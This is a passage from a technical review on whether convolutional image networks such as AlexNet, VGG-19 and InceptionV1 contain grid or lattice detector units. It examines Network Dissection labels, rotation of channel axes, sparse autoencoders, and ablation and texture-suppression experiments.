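The number of grid units also depends on which labels count as lattices. Another 24 channels pass as perforated, dotted, polka-dotted or studded. A perforated metal sheet repeats in two directions as clearly as a wire mesh, but dots can also be scattered irregularly, and the labels don't distinguish the two. Only seven channels pass as banded, lined or striped. It would be surprising if conv3 really had more detectors for lattices than for stripes, since a network needs stripe detectors to build lattice detectors. Some stripe detectors may have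 ended up under "grid" for the reason given above, and others may respond too weakly to any one label to pass.

AlexNet's conv3 has a receptive field 99 pixels wide, compared with 24 for VGG-19's conv3_1, so it can contain several periods of a much coarser grid. The two layers are therefore not close counterparts, despite their similar names.

Lattice labels also appear in conv5, the last convolutional layer. In an AlexNet trained on Places, MIT CSAIL found that 102 of the layer's 256 channels passed after about 1.2 million training iterations, including four labelled "grid" and three labelled "chequered". After about 2.4 million iterations, it found five "grid" channels, including the original four, and at least three "chequered" ones. About 2 per cent of channels are labelled "grid" in both conv5 and conv3, so detectors that match grids don't seem to be confined to the middle of the network.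 MIT CSAIL found no channel in the first layer of the ImageNet AlexNet that passed with a lattice label.

Units can be labelled as lattice-like even in networks trained without human labels. In a self-supervised network, which learns from a task generated from the data itself, MIT CSAIL found that 37 of 256 channels passed, and at least three of those were labelled "chequered". Zhou and colleagues report that self-supervised networks have many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. They also found more texture detectors in an AlexNet trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The number of texture detectors therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

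In the InceptionV1 survey, researchers sorted 1,056 channels into families by hand. The periodic families include the hatch textures in conv2d2. A person can recognise a pattern that no Broden label describes, but this method has no numerical cut-off that another researcher could apply in the same way. The researchers caution that the families are ad hoc, so a family's size isn't a reliable count of one kind of detector.

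### One layer at three points in training

If training creates lattice detectors, a network should have few or none at the start. MIT CSAIL published the labels for conv3 of an AlexNet at several points during its training on Places. In its table, 55 channels already pass at iteration 9, when the network has seen only 2,304 images (256 per iteration) and its weights are probably still close to their random starting values. The count rises to 76 by iteration 27,396 and to 101 by iteration 300,818.

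| Iteration | Images processed | Channels that pass | Different labels | Grid | Chequered | Other lattice labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2304 | 55 | 10 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| 27,396 | 7 million | 76 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 1 waffled |
| 300,818 | 77 million | 101 | 38 | 10 | 4 | 2 honeycombed |

The almost untrained network has 39 lattice labels, more than twice as many as the trained one. Of these, 37 are "chequered", but none of those channels still passes as "chequered" at iteration 300,818. Two of them end with other lattice labels, one "grid" and one "honeycombed", which is about the number expected by chance if 16 of the 384 channels have lattice labels at the end.

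Contrast is a plausible reason for the early labels. Chequered cloths and boards often have black and white squares with sharp edges across the whole image. In a network with nearly random weights, doubling an image's contrast roughly doubles the spread of a channel's outputs, and Network Dissection counts only the most extreme outputs. Suppose the outputs follow a bell curve, and their spread is twice as large on chequered images as on others. A threshold that the channel exceeds on 0.5 per cent of the area of other images is then one that it exceeds on about 10 per cent of the area of chequered images. With 100 images per label, the IoU is

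9.9 / (100 + 23) = 0.08

which equals the highest "chequered" score at iteration 9. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how the outputs are distributed. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving all the texture images the same contrast and computing the labels again.

Other labels can appear just as early. At iteration 9, two conv3 channels match "sky" with an IoU of 0.09, higher than any "sky" channel in the same layer at iteration 300,818. In conv4, MIT CSAIL found that 166 of 384 channels passed by iteration 1,108, at least 19 of them as "grass". Yet when Zhou and colleagues followed conv5 through training, they saw object and part detectors emerge only at about 10,000 iterations. The early labels probably reflect simple properties such as brightness, colour and contrast.

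The number of different labels is a better sign of learning than the number of channels that pass. MIT CSAIL reports that conv5 had 88 passing channels with 29 different labels at iteration 12,164. By about 1.2 million iterations, the passing channels had increased only to 102, while the labels had more than doubled to 64.

Unlike the "chequered" labels, the "grid" labels increase from two to six to ten. Five of the six "grid" channels at iteration 27,396 still have that label at iteration 300,818, and the IoU of one of them rises from 0.05 to 0.11. The only "chequered" channel at iteration 27,396 also keeps its label, and its IoU rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Once training is well under way, these channels seem to keep detecting the same pattern and match it better over time.

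A proper baseline would be the same network before any training, from several random initializations. Zhou and colleagues test an AlexNet with random weights but don't give lattice counts for it. The table for iteration 9 is a rough substitute. Its highest IoU is 0.05 for "grid", 0.08 for "chequered" and 0.01 for "honeycombed". Eleven of the 16 channels at iteration 300,818 exceed the maximum for their label: seven "grid", two "chequered" and both "honeycombed" channels.

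Applying the same limits to the AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places leaves 13 of its 19 lattice channels. This comparison is less direct because the training photographs differ. Both comparisons are also incomplete because the tables list only each channel's best label, so a channel whose best label at iteration 9 is "chequered" could have an unlisted "grid" score above 0.05.

Even a score well above the baseline doesn't show that the network has a channel dedicated to grids. When the researchers randomly mixed the channels of a conv4 layer, at least 11 of the mixtures were still labeled "grid", with IoUs of up to 0.17 in MIT CSAIL's table.

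### Tolerance in trained and random networks

Cadena and colleagues directly compared trained and random weights by repeating their search for varied images on a network with VGG-19's architecture and random weights, but they measured tolerance rather than labels. For each unit, they first ran the search without rewarding variety, and scaled both the resulting activation and the smallest distance between two images to 1. They then measured how far this distance could increase before the average activation fell below 90 per cent of its original value.

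In the trained network, the distance at least doubled for units from all 256 channels of conv3_1, and for some it rose a hundredfold. Units in the random network didn't show this increase, and Cadena and colleagues conclude that training produces the tolerance. In their supplementary results, they report the same difference in every VGG-19 layer they studied, from conv1_2 to conv3_4.

The hundredfold figure needs care because it is relative to the images from the first search. If several of those runs end at nearly the same image, as they did for the simulated complex cell, the smallest distance is close to zero, and even modest variety multiplies it many times. If the runs for a random unit end at quite different images, the distance has less room to grow, even though the unit responds to all of them. The distances are also measured in each network's own preceding layer, so a given ratio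 may not correspond to the same visible difference in both networks. Comparing the images from both networks with one common distance measure would remove most of this uncertainty.

Both results can be true because they concern different properties. Network Dissection finds which labelled images contain a channel's most extreme outputs. Cadena and colleagues' test measures how much the image can change before a single unit's response drops. A channel with random weights can match "chequered" because some of its units happen to line up with the squares in each photograph. Each of those units may still respond at only one phase, in which case it would tolerate little change. Conversely, a trained unit that behaves like a complex cell is tolerant but has no preference for a lattice.

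Neither result gives the number of grid units that training creates. Cadena and colleagues' comparison covers all the channels in conv3_1, but they don't report how many prefer grids. An experimenter could get the count by applying the comparison between the grid and its gratings to every channel of one network before and after training.

That experiment needs the untrained network because random filters often pass the comparison. Suppose a linear filter followed by a ReLU has a response of *a* to a vertical grating and *b* to a horizontal one, each at its best phase. Its response to the sum of the two gratings, scaled to the same norm as each, is (*a* + *b*)/√2. This is larger than both *a* and *b* if the smaller response is more than 41 per cent of the larger. For a large filter with independent random weights, the probability of this is 1/√2, or about 71 per cent.

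Requiring a bigger difference would exclude these accidental grid units. A linear filter's response to the grid can be at most 41 per cent higher than its stronger response to a grating, which happens when a and b are equal. For the H + V model with a threshold of 0.5, it is about 83 per cent higher. Random networks with several layers might sometimes exceed the 41 per cent limit too, so the experimenter would still have to subtract the number of grid units found before training.

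## Is the pattern carried by one unit or by several?

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and some patterns are distributed, meaning the network needs several units together to detect them. Counting grid units one channel at a time overlooks this, because it assumes that each pattern has its own channel. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than a network has things to recognise in a complex scene, so at least some channels must be used for more than one thing. Researchers use the term superposition when a layer represents more patterns than it has channels by giving each pattern a different combination of channels.

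A unit that responds to very different objects isn't necessarily polysemantic. Fong and Vedaldi show an AlexNet channel that responds to sheep, horses and cows, probably because it detects the torso of a grazing animal. Similarly, a unit that responds to keyboards, fences and office blocks may detect grids.

"Distributed" is also ambiguous. A layer could have several grid units, such as one for dark grids, one for light grids and one for coarse grids, which together detect photographs of grids better than any one of them does. Or it could have no single unit that prefers grids, only a combination of units that does.

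### A grid direction between two units

The outputs of all the channels at one position form a vector, with one axis for each unit. Suppose a layer has only two units, and three patterns produce these outputs:

| Pattern | Unit A | Unit B | (A + B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Lettering | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Grid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Fur and lettering together | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The grid's direction lies halfway between the axes of units A and B. Unit A responds more to fur than to grids, so its optimised image and the photographs that activate it most strongly would show fur. Unit B would look like a lettering detector. Someone who examined the units one at a time would conclude that the layer has no grid detector.

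The next layer can still detect the grid. A unit that computes ReLU((A + B)/√2 − 0.71) gives 0.29 for the grid and 0 for fur or lettering alone. But it gives 0.71 when fur and lettering appear together, a false positive. Two units can therefore represent three patterns fairly reliably only if the patterns rarely occur in the same place.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the grid response on a single axis but splits the fur response across two, at 0.71 and −0.71. A rotation can therefore create single-channel detectors as well as destroy them. If training did not tend to align features with individual channels, a rotation would create about as many of these detectors as it destroyed.

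### Rotating a whole layer

Zhou and colleagues tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. They were checking an earlier claim that random combinations of high-level units are as interpretable as the units themselves. If f(x) is the vector of 256 channel outputs at one position, the rotated vector is

r = Q f(x)

where Q is a random 256×256 rotation matrix. To produce Q, they filled a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes the rows perpendicular and gives each a length of 1. Every new channel is then a weighted sum of all the old ones.

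The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q undoes it. If the later layers compute g(f(x)), then g(Qᵀr) gives the same result, where r = Qf(x). If the next step is a convolution with weights W, applying it to r with weights WQᵀ instead gives the same output.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated outputs. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3 per cent accuracy on Places and retrained its fully connected layers from new random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with unrotated outputs and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

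Yet the rotation reduced the number of different labels that Network Dissection found in conv5 by 80 per cent. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, and ten full rotations of each of two networks, one trained on Places and one on ImageNet, confirmed the drop. For most labels, the best single unit was also a better match than the best mixture. One mixture's strongest image patches consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

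The trained network's axes are therefore special, at least for the labels in conv5. This may be because ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives a unit's axis a role in the computation that a random direction doesn't have.

This alignment may be stronger in some networks than in others. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet substantially reduced the number of labels, while accuracy rose from about 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suspect that batch normalisation makes the axes easier to rotate during training. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, so some of its patterns may be spread across channels. This could partly explain why Cadena and colleagues, who examined single units, found almost no phase-invariant texture detectors in its early layers.

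### Grid labels after rotation

Grid labels seem to persist under rotation much better than object labels. The mixed conv4 channels mentioned earlier come from a full rotation of this kind. In MIT CSAIL's table, 49 of the 384 pass the cut-off, and 22 of these match "grid" better than any other label. The best of the 22 has an IoU of 0.17. Under the assumptions used to interpret IoU scores in the last section, about three quarters of its active area would be on grid images, even though it is a random mixture of all 384 original channels.

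MIT CSAIL doesn't identify the network, so an exact comparison before and after rotation isn't possible. A rough comparison is possible with the unrotated conv3 layers of two AlexNets, which are one layer earlier but also have 384 channels.

| Layer | Channels that pass | Different labels | "Grid" channels | Object channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv3, trained on Places | 101 | 38 | 10 | at least 19 |
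| conv3, trained on ImageNet and Places | 110 | 40 | 8 | at least 19 |
| conv4, fully rotated | 49 | 17 | 22 | 7 |

The difference in objects probably isn't due to comparing conv3 with conv4, because object detectors generally become more common in later layers. Zhou and colleagues had people describe the channels of an unrotated conv4 layer, which gave 127 object channels and 72 texture channels. After rotation, MIT CSAIL's table lists 7 object channels and 41 texture channels. People's descriptions aren't equivalent to IoU labels, but the reversal is large. The highest IoU for any object after rotation is 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the best "grass" channel in MIT CSAIL's unrotated conv3 table for the network trained on both datasets.

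Contrast could explain why "grid" does so well. For a position whose activation vector has length L, the outputs of different random mixtures have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

L / √384

Network Dissection labels each channel by its extreme outputs, and positions with long vectors produce the most extreme outputs in many mixtures. If high-contrast grids produce the longest vectors, many mixtures will match "grid" without being usefully selective for grids. Contrast may also explain the "chequered" labels in the almost untrained network.

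Alternatively, many conv4 channels may respond weakly to grids, so that grid photographs share a direction that random mixtures often pick up by chance. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by dividing each activation vector by its length before rotating it, which would remove any advantage from contrast alone but preserve a shared grid direction.

Under either explanation, the label "grid" depends less on the original axes than object labels do. The counts of "grid" channels are therefore weak evidence that training reserves particular units for grids. Network Dissection doesn't test whether a channel is a grid unit in the stricter sense, so that could still depend on the axes. A good test for the dark-grid unit in VGG-19 would be to run Cadena and colleagues' search on random mixtures of conv3_1's 256 channels. If the mixtures produced equally clear grids, the unit's own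 axis would not be special.

### Single channels against learned combinations

Random mixtures show what happens in a typical direction, but a network may have a few good directions that random sampling misses. Fong and Vedaldi looked for these by learning the best combination of channels for each Broden label, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

Two tasks were each run with a combination of channels and with a single channel for comparison. In the segmentation task, a weighted sum of thresholded channel outputs predicted which pixels had a given label. This task left out textures because their labels apply to whole images. In the classification task, which included textures, a weighted sum of the channels' average outputs predicted whether a label applied to the image.

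Combinations of channels did better on average than single channels in both tasks. In classification, the combination was at least as accurate as the best single channel for 85 per cent of labels in conv3 and 88 per cent in conv5. Most of the exceptions had few training examples; in conv5, 103 of the 133 had at most 20 training images. Accuracy for most categories stopped improving once the combination included about 50 of the 256 channels.

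These percentages cover all categories together, so they don't show how many channels "grid" needs. They also can't be used to tell which of the two meanings of "distributed" applies. If separate units detect dark, light and coarse grids, a combination will detect grids better than any one of them, even though all three are good grid units.

A classifier can recognise photographs of grids without any grid units by combining channels that detect vertical stripes with channels that detect horizontal stripes. It could learn that photographs with both kinds of stripe usually show grids, although neither the channels nor their weighted sum requires the stripes to cross. Averaging each channel over the image discards position, so an image with vertical stripes in one half and horizontal stripes in the other can give the same averages as a fainter grid that fills the image.

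Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often one channel was the best single channel for several labels. In conv1, about 15 per cent of the channels were each best for at least 30 labels in the classification task. Some sharing was unavoidable because there were 18.6 labels for every channel, which weakens this count as evidence for polysemantic units.

Single channels still matter within the combinations. In conv3, the channels that matched a label better on their own tended to get larger weights in the segmentation task, and this correlation was statistically significant for 81 per cent of labels. A channel that matches "grid" well on its own could therefore be an important part of a distributed grid detector.

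### Finding directions without labels

Net2Vec can find directions only for patterns that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from the activations alone. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, so most of them end up at zero for any given input.

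In the two-unit example, the autoencoder could represent the grid's vector as 0.71 times the fur direction plus 0.71 times the lettering direction, for a total strength of 1.41. A separate grid direction would need a strength of only 1, so the penalty favours learning one if grids are common. But the same penalty can lead the autoencoder to misrepresent fur and lettering that appear together as a strong grid, because that takes a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2.

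The same problem arises if A and B detect vertical and horizontal stripes. An autoencoder may learn a combined direction just because the two kinds of stripe often occur together. Finding a grid direction therefore would not show that the layer distinguishes grids from stripes. The direction would still have to pass the same test as a grid unit.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, sampling strong activations more often because most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce weak ones.

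Unit 44 in conv2d1, which the earlier survey of InceptionV1 could not classify, contributes to several directions. Some of these directions respond to brightness gradients, some respond to colour contrast, and some behave like complex Gabors. In mixed3b, the autoencoder found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covers. There could likewise be a grid direction even if no single unit looks like a grid detector.

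Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The double-curve direction became weaker and the single-curve directions stronger, which supports that suspicion. Any grid direction would need a similar check, since it could be a mixture of two stripe directions.

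None of the directions Gorton describes is a grid, but the study gives examples rather than a complete list. At first, it also covered only one of the parallel branches in each of mixed3a and mixed3b. Later autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b showed that many directions spread across branches, so a single-branch autoencoder could easily miss part of a grid direction.

Bozoukov (2025), *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on all the branches together in the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. This method keeps only the 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising activation strength. Most of the directions Bozoukov describes in the 5×5 branches respond to animals, while a 1×1 branch contributes strongly to colour directions. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seems to specialise in complex geometric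 shapes, the closest category to grids, but Bozoukov doesn't report a direction for a grid or any other repeating pattern.

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. They looked for directions matching groups of ImageNet classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and found 90 that covered a whole group in layer 36 of 40. They don't report a grid direction, and one was unlikely to appear because they trained the autoencoders only on the class token. This vector summarises the whole image, but in the early layers it carries almost no information about the image.

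A more direct test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on conv3_1 of VGG-19, find the direction that responds most selectively to drawn grids, and scale it to length 1. If the direction has a weight of 0.95 on channel 13, that channel carries nearly all of the pattern. If the pattern is split equally among five channels, each has a weight of about 0.45. A random direction would typically have a weight of about 0.06 on any one of the 256 channels.

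## What happens to classification when such units are removed?

A channel can respond to grids even if the network doesn't use it to classify images. Researchers test whether a network uses a component through ablation, which means removing the component and measuring how the network's classifications change. Nobody appears to have published an ablation of channels labelled "grid", "chequered" or "meshed", or of the dark-grid unit in VGG-19. Ablations of other channels show how to design such an experiment but don't predict its result.

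### What replaces the missing output

Zero ablation sets a unit's output to 0 for every image, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average output over many images. Suppose a grid channel outputs 2 at the 5 per cent of positions that show a grid and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 0.1. Zero ablation changes the output only at positions with grids. Mean ablation lowers the output at those positions from 2 to 0.1 and raises it everywhere else from 0 to 0.1, so it also slightly changes the channel's output for photographs that contain no grid.

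In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared the two methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they removed more channels, mean ablation did significantly more damage. This is surprising because the mean is the constant that changes a channel's output least, measured by average squared difference. Perhaps the small constants add up. With a hundred channels fixed at their means, the later layers receive weak signals for a hundred patterns at once on every photograph, a combination they have probably never received before.

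A large loss of accuracy can therefore come from unnatural activations rather than missing information. In the example, fixing the grid channel at 2 would signal a grid everywhere. One safeguard is to run both kinds of ablation. Another is to replace the channel's outputs with its outputs for a different photograph, which are values the channel really produces.

The effect also depends on how much is removed. A single unit in conv3_1 affects only a 3×3 block of positions in the next layer, so if a fence fills the photograph, many other positions still respond to the mesh. Most studies therefore remove a whole channel.

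Removing a single channel may have little effect if other channels do the same job. Suppose a network's score for "fence" is the larger of two grid channels' outputs, and both output 1 for a fence. Removing either channel leaves the score at 1, so neither would seem to matter if tested alone, but removing both reduces the score to 0. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the robustness of the networks it examined partly to such redundancy.

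Redundancy is hard to distinguish from lack of use. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) removed random groups of units from a layer, repeating the random choice 100 times. One network lost the most accuracy on class 7 and the least on class 3. It may need fewer units to recognise class 3, or it may represent that class more redundantly, and random removal does not distinguish between these explanations.

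### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Morcos and colleagues tested whether channels that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured each channel's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average output for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, selective channels were actually less important, mostly because of the early layers.

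These results don't show whether pattern detectors matter, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for visual features. Their index is also a poor measure of how many classes a channel responds to. A grid channel that responded with 1 to each of twenty ImageNet classes and 0 to the other 980 would score 0.96, almost as high as a channel that responded only to chainlink fences.

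Measuring harm over all classes together can hide a large loss in one. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a channel that responds to beds from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Every class has the same number of test images, so an overall loss of 0.2 points is a net loss of 73 points summed over the 365 classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for about half of it.

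Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and for more than half of the conv5 channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. But with many classes, the worst-affected one can lose a lot of accuracy by chance. Suppose an ablation turns a random 2 per cent of images from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right. Overall accuracy stays the same, but with 200 test images per class, the worst of 365 classes would typically lose 4 or 5 points. On ImageNet, with 50 validation images per class, the worst of the 1000 classes would lose about 10 points. Experimenters should therefore choose which classes to examine before removing any units.

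As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of channels, one at a time, which reduced accuracy on particular classes less than removing real channels did. They also removed the most important channels for a class one after another, which lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average after five channels and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random channels made a negligible difference.

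Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test in both directions on conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They ranked its 512 channels by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They used training images for the ranking and separate validation images to measure the effect.

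| Channels set to zero | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four channels most important for recognising a ski resort respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The top 20 channels are nearly enough to recognise one in this two-way test, and without them the network does little better than guess. Across scene classes, removing a class's top 20 channels lowers accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 percentage points.

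Bau and colleagues chose these channels for their effect on a class, so the large effect of removing them is unsurprising. A grid experiment would choose channels for what they respond to, which may predict their importance poorly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection to Network Dissection's labels, and predicts that removing all 37 of a ResNet's airplane units would do little to reduce its ability to detect airplanes. That prediction is untested. Zhou and colleagues found that labels carry some information about a channel's role. They used a simple classifier to predict which class a channel's removal would hurt most, based on how well the channel matched each label. The classifier was correct in 39 per cent of cases on networks it had not been trained on.

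None of these numbers transfer to grid units. The bed and snow channels are in the last convolutional layer, where each strongly affects a few scenes. VGG-19 has eleven more convolutional layers after conv3_1. Those layers could compensate for a missing grid channel, or they could use its output for hundreds of classes.

### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have improved the choice of channels and the controls. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks a network's channels by how strongly each one's reconstruction of a single photograph concentrates on the tail of a Birman cat. The researchers then tested this ranking on all the Birman test images. With 70 per cent of the channels removed, the class probability was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83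 over 50 random orders. The choice of channels therefore matters, since removing as many at random did much less harm than removing the tail channels first.

Choosing which units to remove by their activity alone can be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares grouping hidden units in vision transformers by how active they are together with grouping them by how they contribute to the output. In the deeper half of the network, removing the activity-based groups for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. The contribution-based groups were better targeted. Similarly, a channel that is active on images of fences may matter more for recognizing something else.

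The result also depends on how many channels are removed. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) repeated an ablation with several cut-offs for choosing channels, though in networks that clean up noisy images rather than classify them. Removing 186 channels reduced the effect being studied by 57 per cent, removing 84 reduced it by 36 per cent, and removing 19 reduced it by 9 per cent. The uncertainty was large, with a 95 per cent interval from 20 to 144 per cent for the group of 84.

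Other studies test which channels a classifier can do without. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) identified channels in an Inception V3 that were active only sporadically or that responded to the image border regardless of the image's content. It then removed such channels step by step while tracking performance on ImageNet. This method suits a search for smaller networks, but an overall score would not reveal a loss of accuracy confined to images of fences.

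Accuracy is also coarse, because it changes only when the top answer does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds the margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. If the margin for a fence falls from 6 to 1, the network still classifies it correctly, but most of the evidence favoring that answer is gone.

### A decisive experiment for grid units

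The experimenter would first use the drawn patterns described earlier to find the grid channels in a layer such as conv3_1. They could then use training photographs to check that these channels also respond to real meshes. To keep the test fair, they would not use the validation photographs to choose channels.

The classes to compare also have to be chosen before the units are removed. ImageNet has classes with regular structure, including chainlink fence, honeycomb and crossword puzzle, and hundreds without it. Crossword puzzles and most chainlink fences have lines that cross at about a right angle, but honeycombs don't, so removing detectors of perpendicular lines should reduce accuracy less on honeycombs than on the other two.

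The experimenter would then remove all the chosen channels together and compare the result with removing many random groups of the same size. The random groups should come from the same layer and have a similar average activation, because removing highly active channels does more damage whatever they detect. Grid channels are probably most active on the regular classes, so the groups should also have similar activation on those photographs. A group of stripe channels would be another useful control. If removing it lowers accuracy on fences just as much, the network may need the stripes rather than the grid.

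The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the validation set has 50 images for each of 1000 classes, and the grid group contains 12 of the layer's 256 channels.

| Accuracy (invented) | Full network | Grid group removed | Random groups removed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1000 classes | 72.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Chainlink fence | 80% | 42% | 78% |
| Honeycomb | 86% | 80% | 84% |
| Crossword puzzle | 90% | 72% | 90% |

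Removing either the grid group or a random group lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or 100 of 50,000 images. But removing the grid group reduces the number of correctly classified chainlink fence images by 19 out of 50, while removing a random group reduces it by one on average. Accuracy on classes with regular patterns falls by 20.5 points more than on other classes when the grid group is removed, compared with 1.1 points more for random groups. If none of 1000 random groups reduced the number of correctly classified fence images by more than five, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

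A null result would be harder to interpret, because the network might not use grids to recognise fences, or it might have other channels that detect grids. The experimenter could remove larger groups of channels, or subtract a learned grid direction from the whole layer in case the grid signal is spread across many channels. Repeating the test with both zero and mean ablation, and measuring margins as well as accuracy, would show whether either conclusion depends on the method.

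### Changing the image instead of the network

Researchers can also leave the network alone and remove a pattern from its input. The best-known experiments of this kind concern texture in general. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made cue-conflict images by style transfer, combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The set contains 1280 images from 16 categories. The shape bias is

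n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of images that the network classifies by shape and n_t the number it classifies by texture. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture, while people mostly followed shape.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) uses the same test and reports that a ResNet-50 chose the texture category for 55 per cent of such images, and for 70 per cent when the shape came from an unfamiliar category.

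In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the style-transfer images used to compare shape and texture favour texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and also copies colours and pieces of outline from the texture source. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A preference between conflicting cues also doesn't show how much a network needs either cue in an ordinary photograph.

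Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of patches and shuffling them, using 3×3 patches for global shape and 6×6 for local shape. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but tends to keep strong edges. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

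| What they suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Local shape | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Texture | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By this measure, the networks rely mainly on local shape, and better training considerably reduces that reliance. But the two treatments may not be equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' checks, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, while 6×6 shuffling reduced the similarity of edges to about a fifth.

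Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and measured how well these separate the 16 categories, as the ratio J of the scatter between categories to the scatter within them. The damage done by a treatment is

1 − J(treated) / J(original)

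so a fall in J from 2.0 to 1.5 counts as 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but matching the damage may not be the only reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch shuffling with a gentler-looking warp that leaves no seams. In their initial test, which used one fixed strength of each treatment and no matching, four of the five networks did worse with blurring than with warping. ResNet-50's retained accuracy was 64 per cent after blurring and 72 per cent after warping. Applying the same matching to patch shuffling would show how much of the reversal comes from the new treatment. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the treatments,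 networks and features they tested.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also challenge the original test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image showed, and built a new set of clearer images with honeycomb among its texture classes. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones. They also point out that shape bias is only a ratio, so a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent.

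### From texture to grid units

Even if convolutional networks rely on texture, they may not rely on grid units. Texture includes fur, bark and elephant skin, which a network could use without detecting a lattice. It could also recognise a mesh from separate stripe channels.

The treatments don't isolate grids either. Blurring removes a fine mesh but leaves a lattice of thick, widely spaced bars, so whether a grid counts as texture depends on its scale. Warping disturbs even spacing, which might be what a grid unit detects, yet Jiang and colleagues count the resulting loss as reliance on shape. Patch shuffling also disrupts grids. Dividing a 224-pixel photograph 6×6 gives patches about 37 pixels wide, so only about 14 per cent of the possible positions for a 24-pixel receptive field lie within a single patch. Most conv3_1 units would therefore have a seam in their receptive field, with broken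 lines and a false edge.

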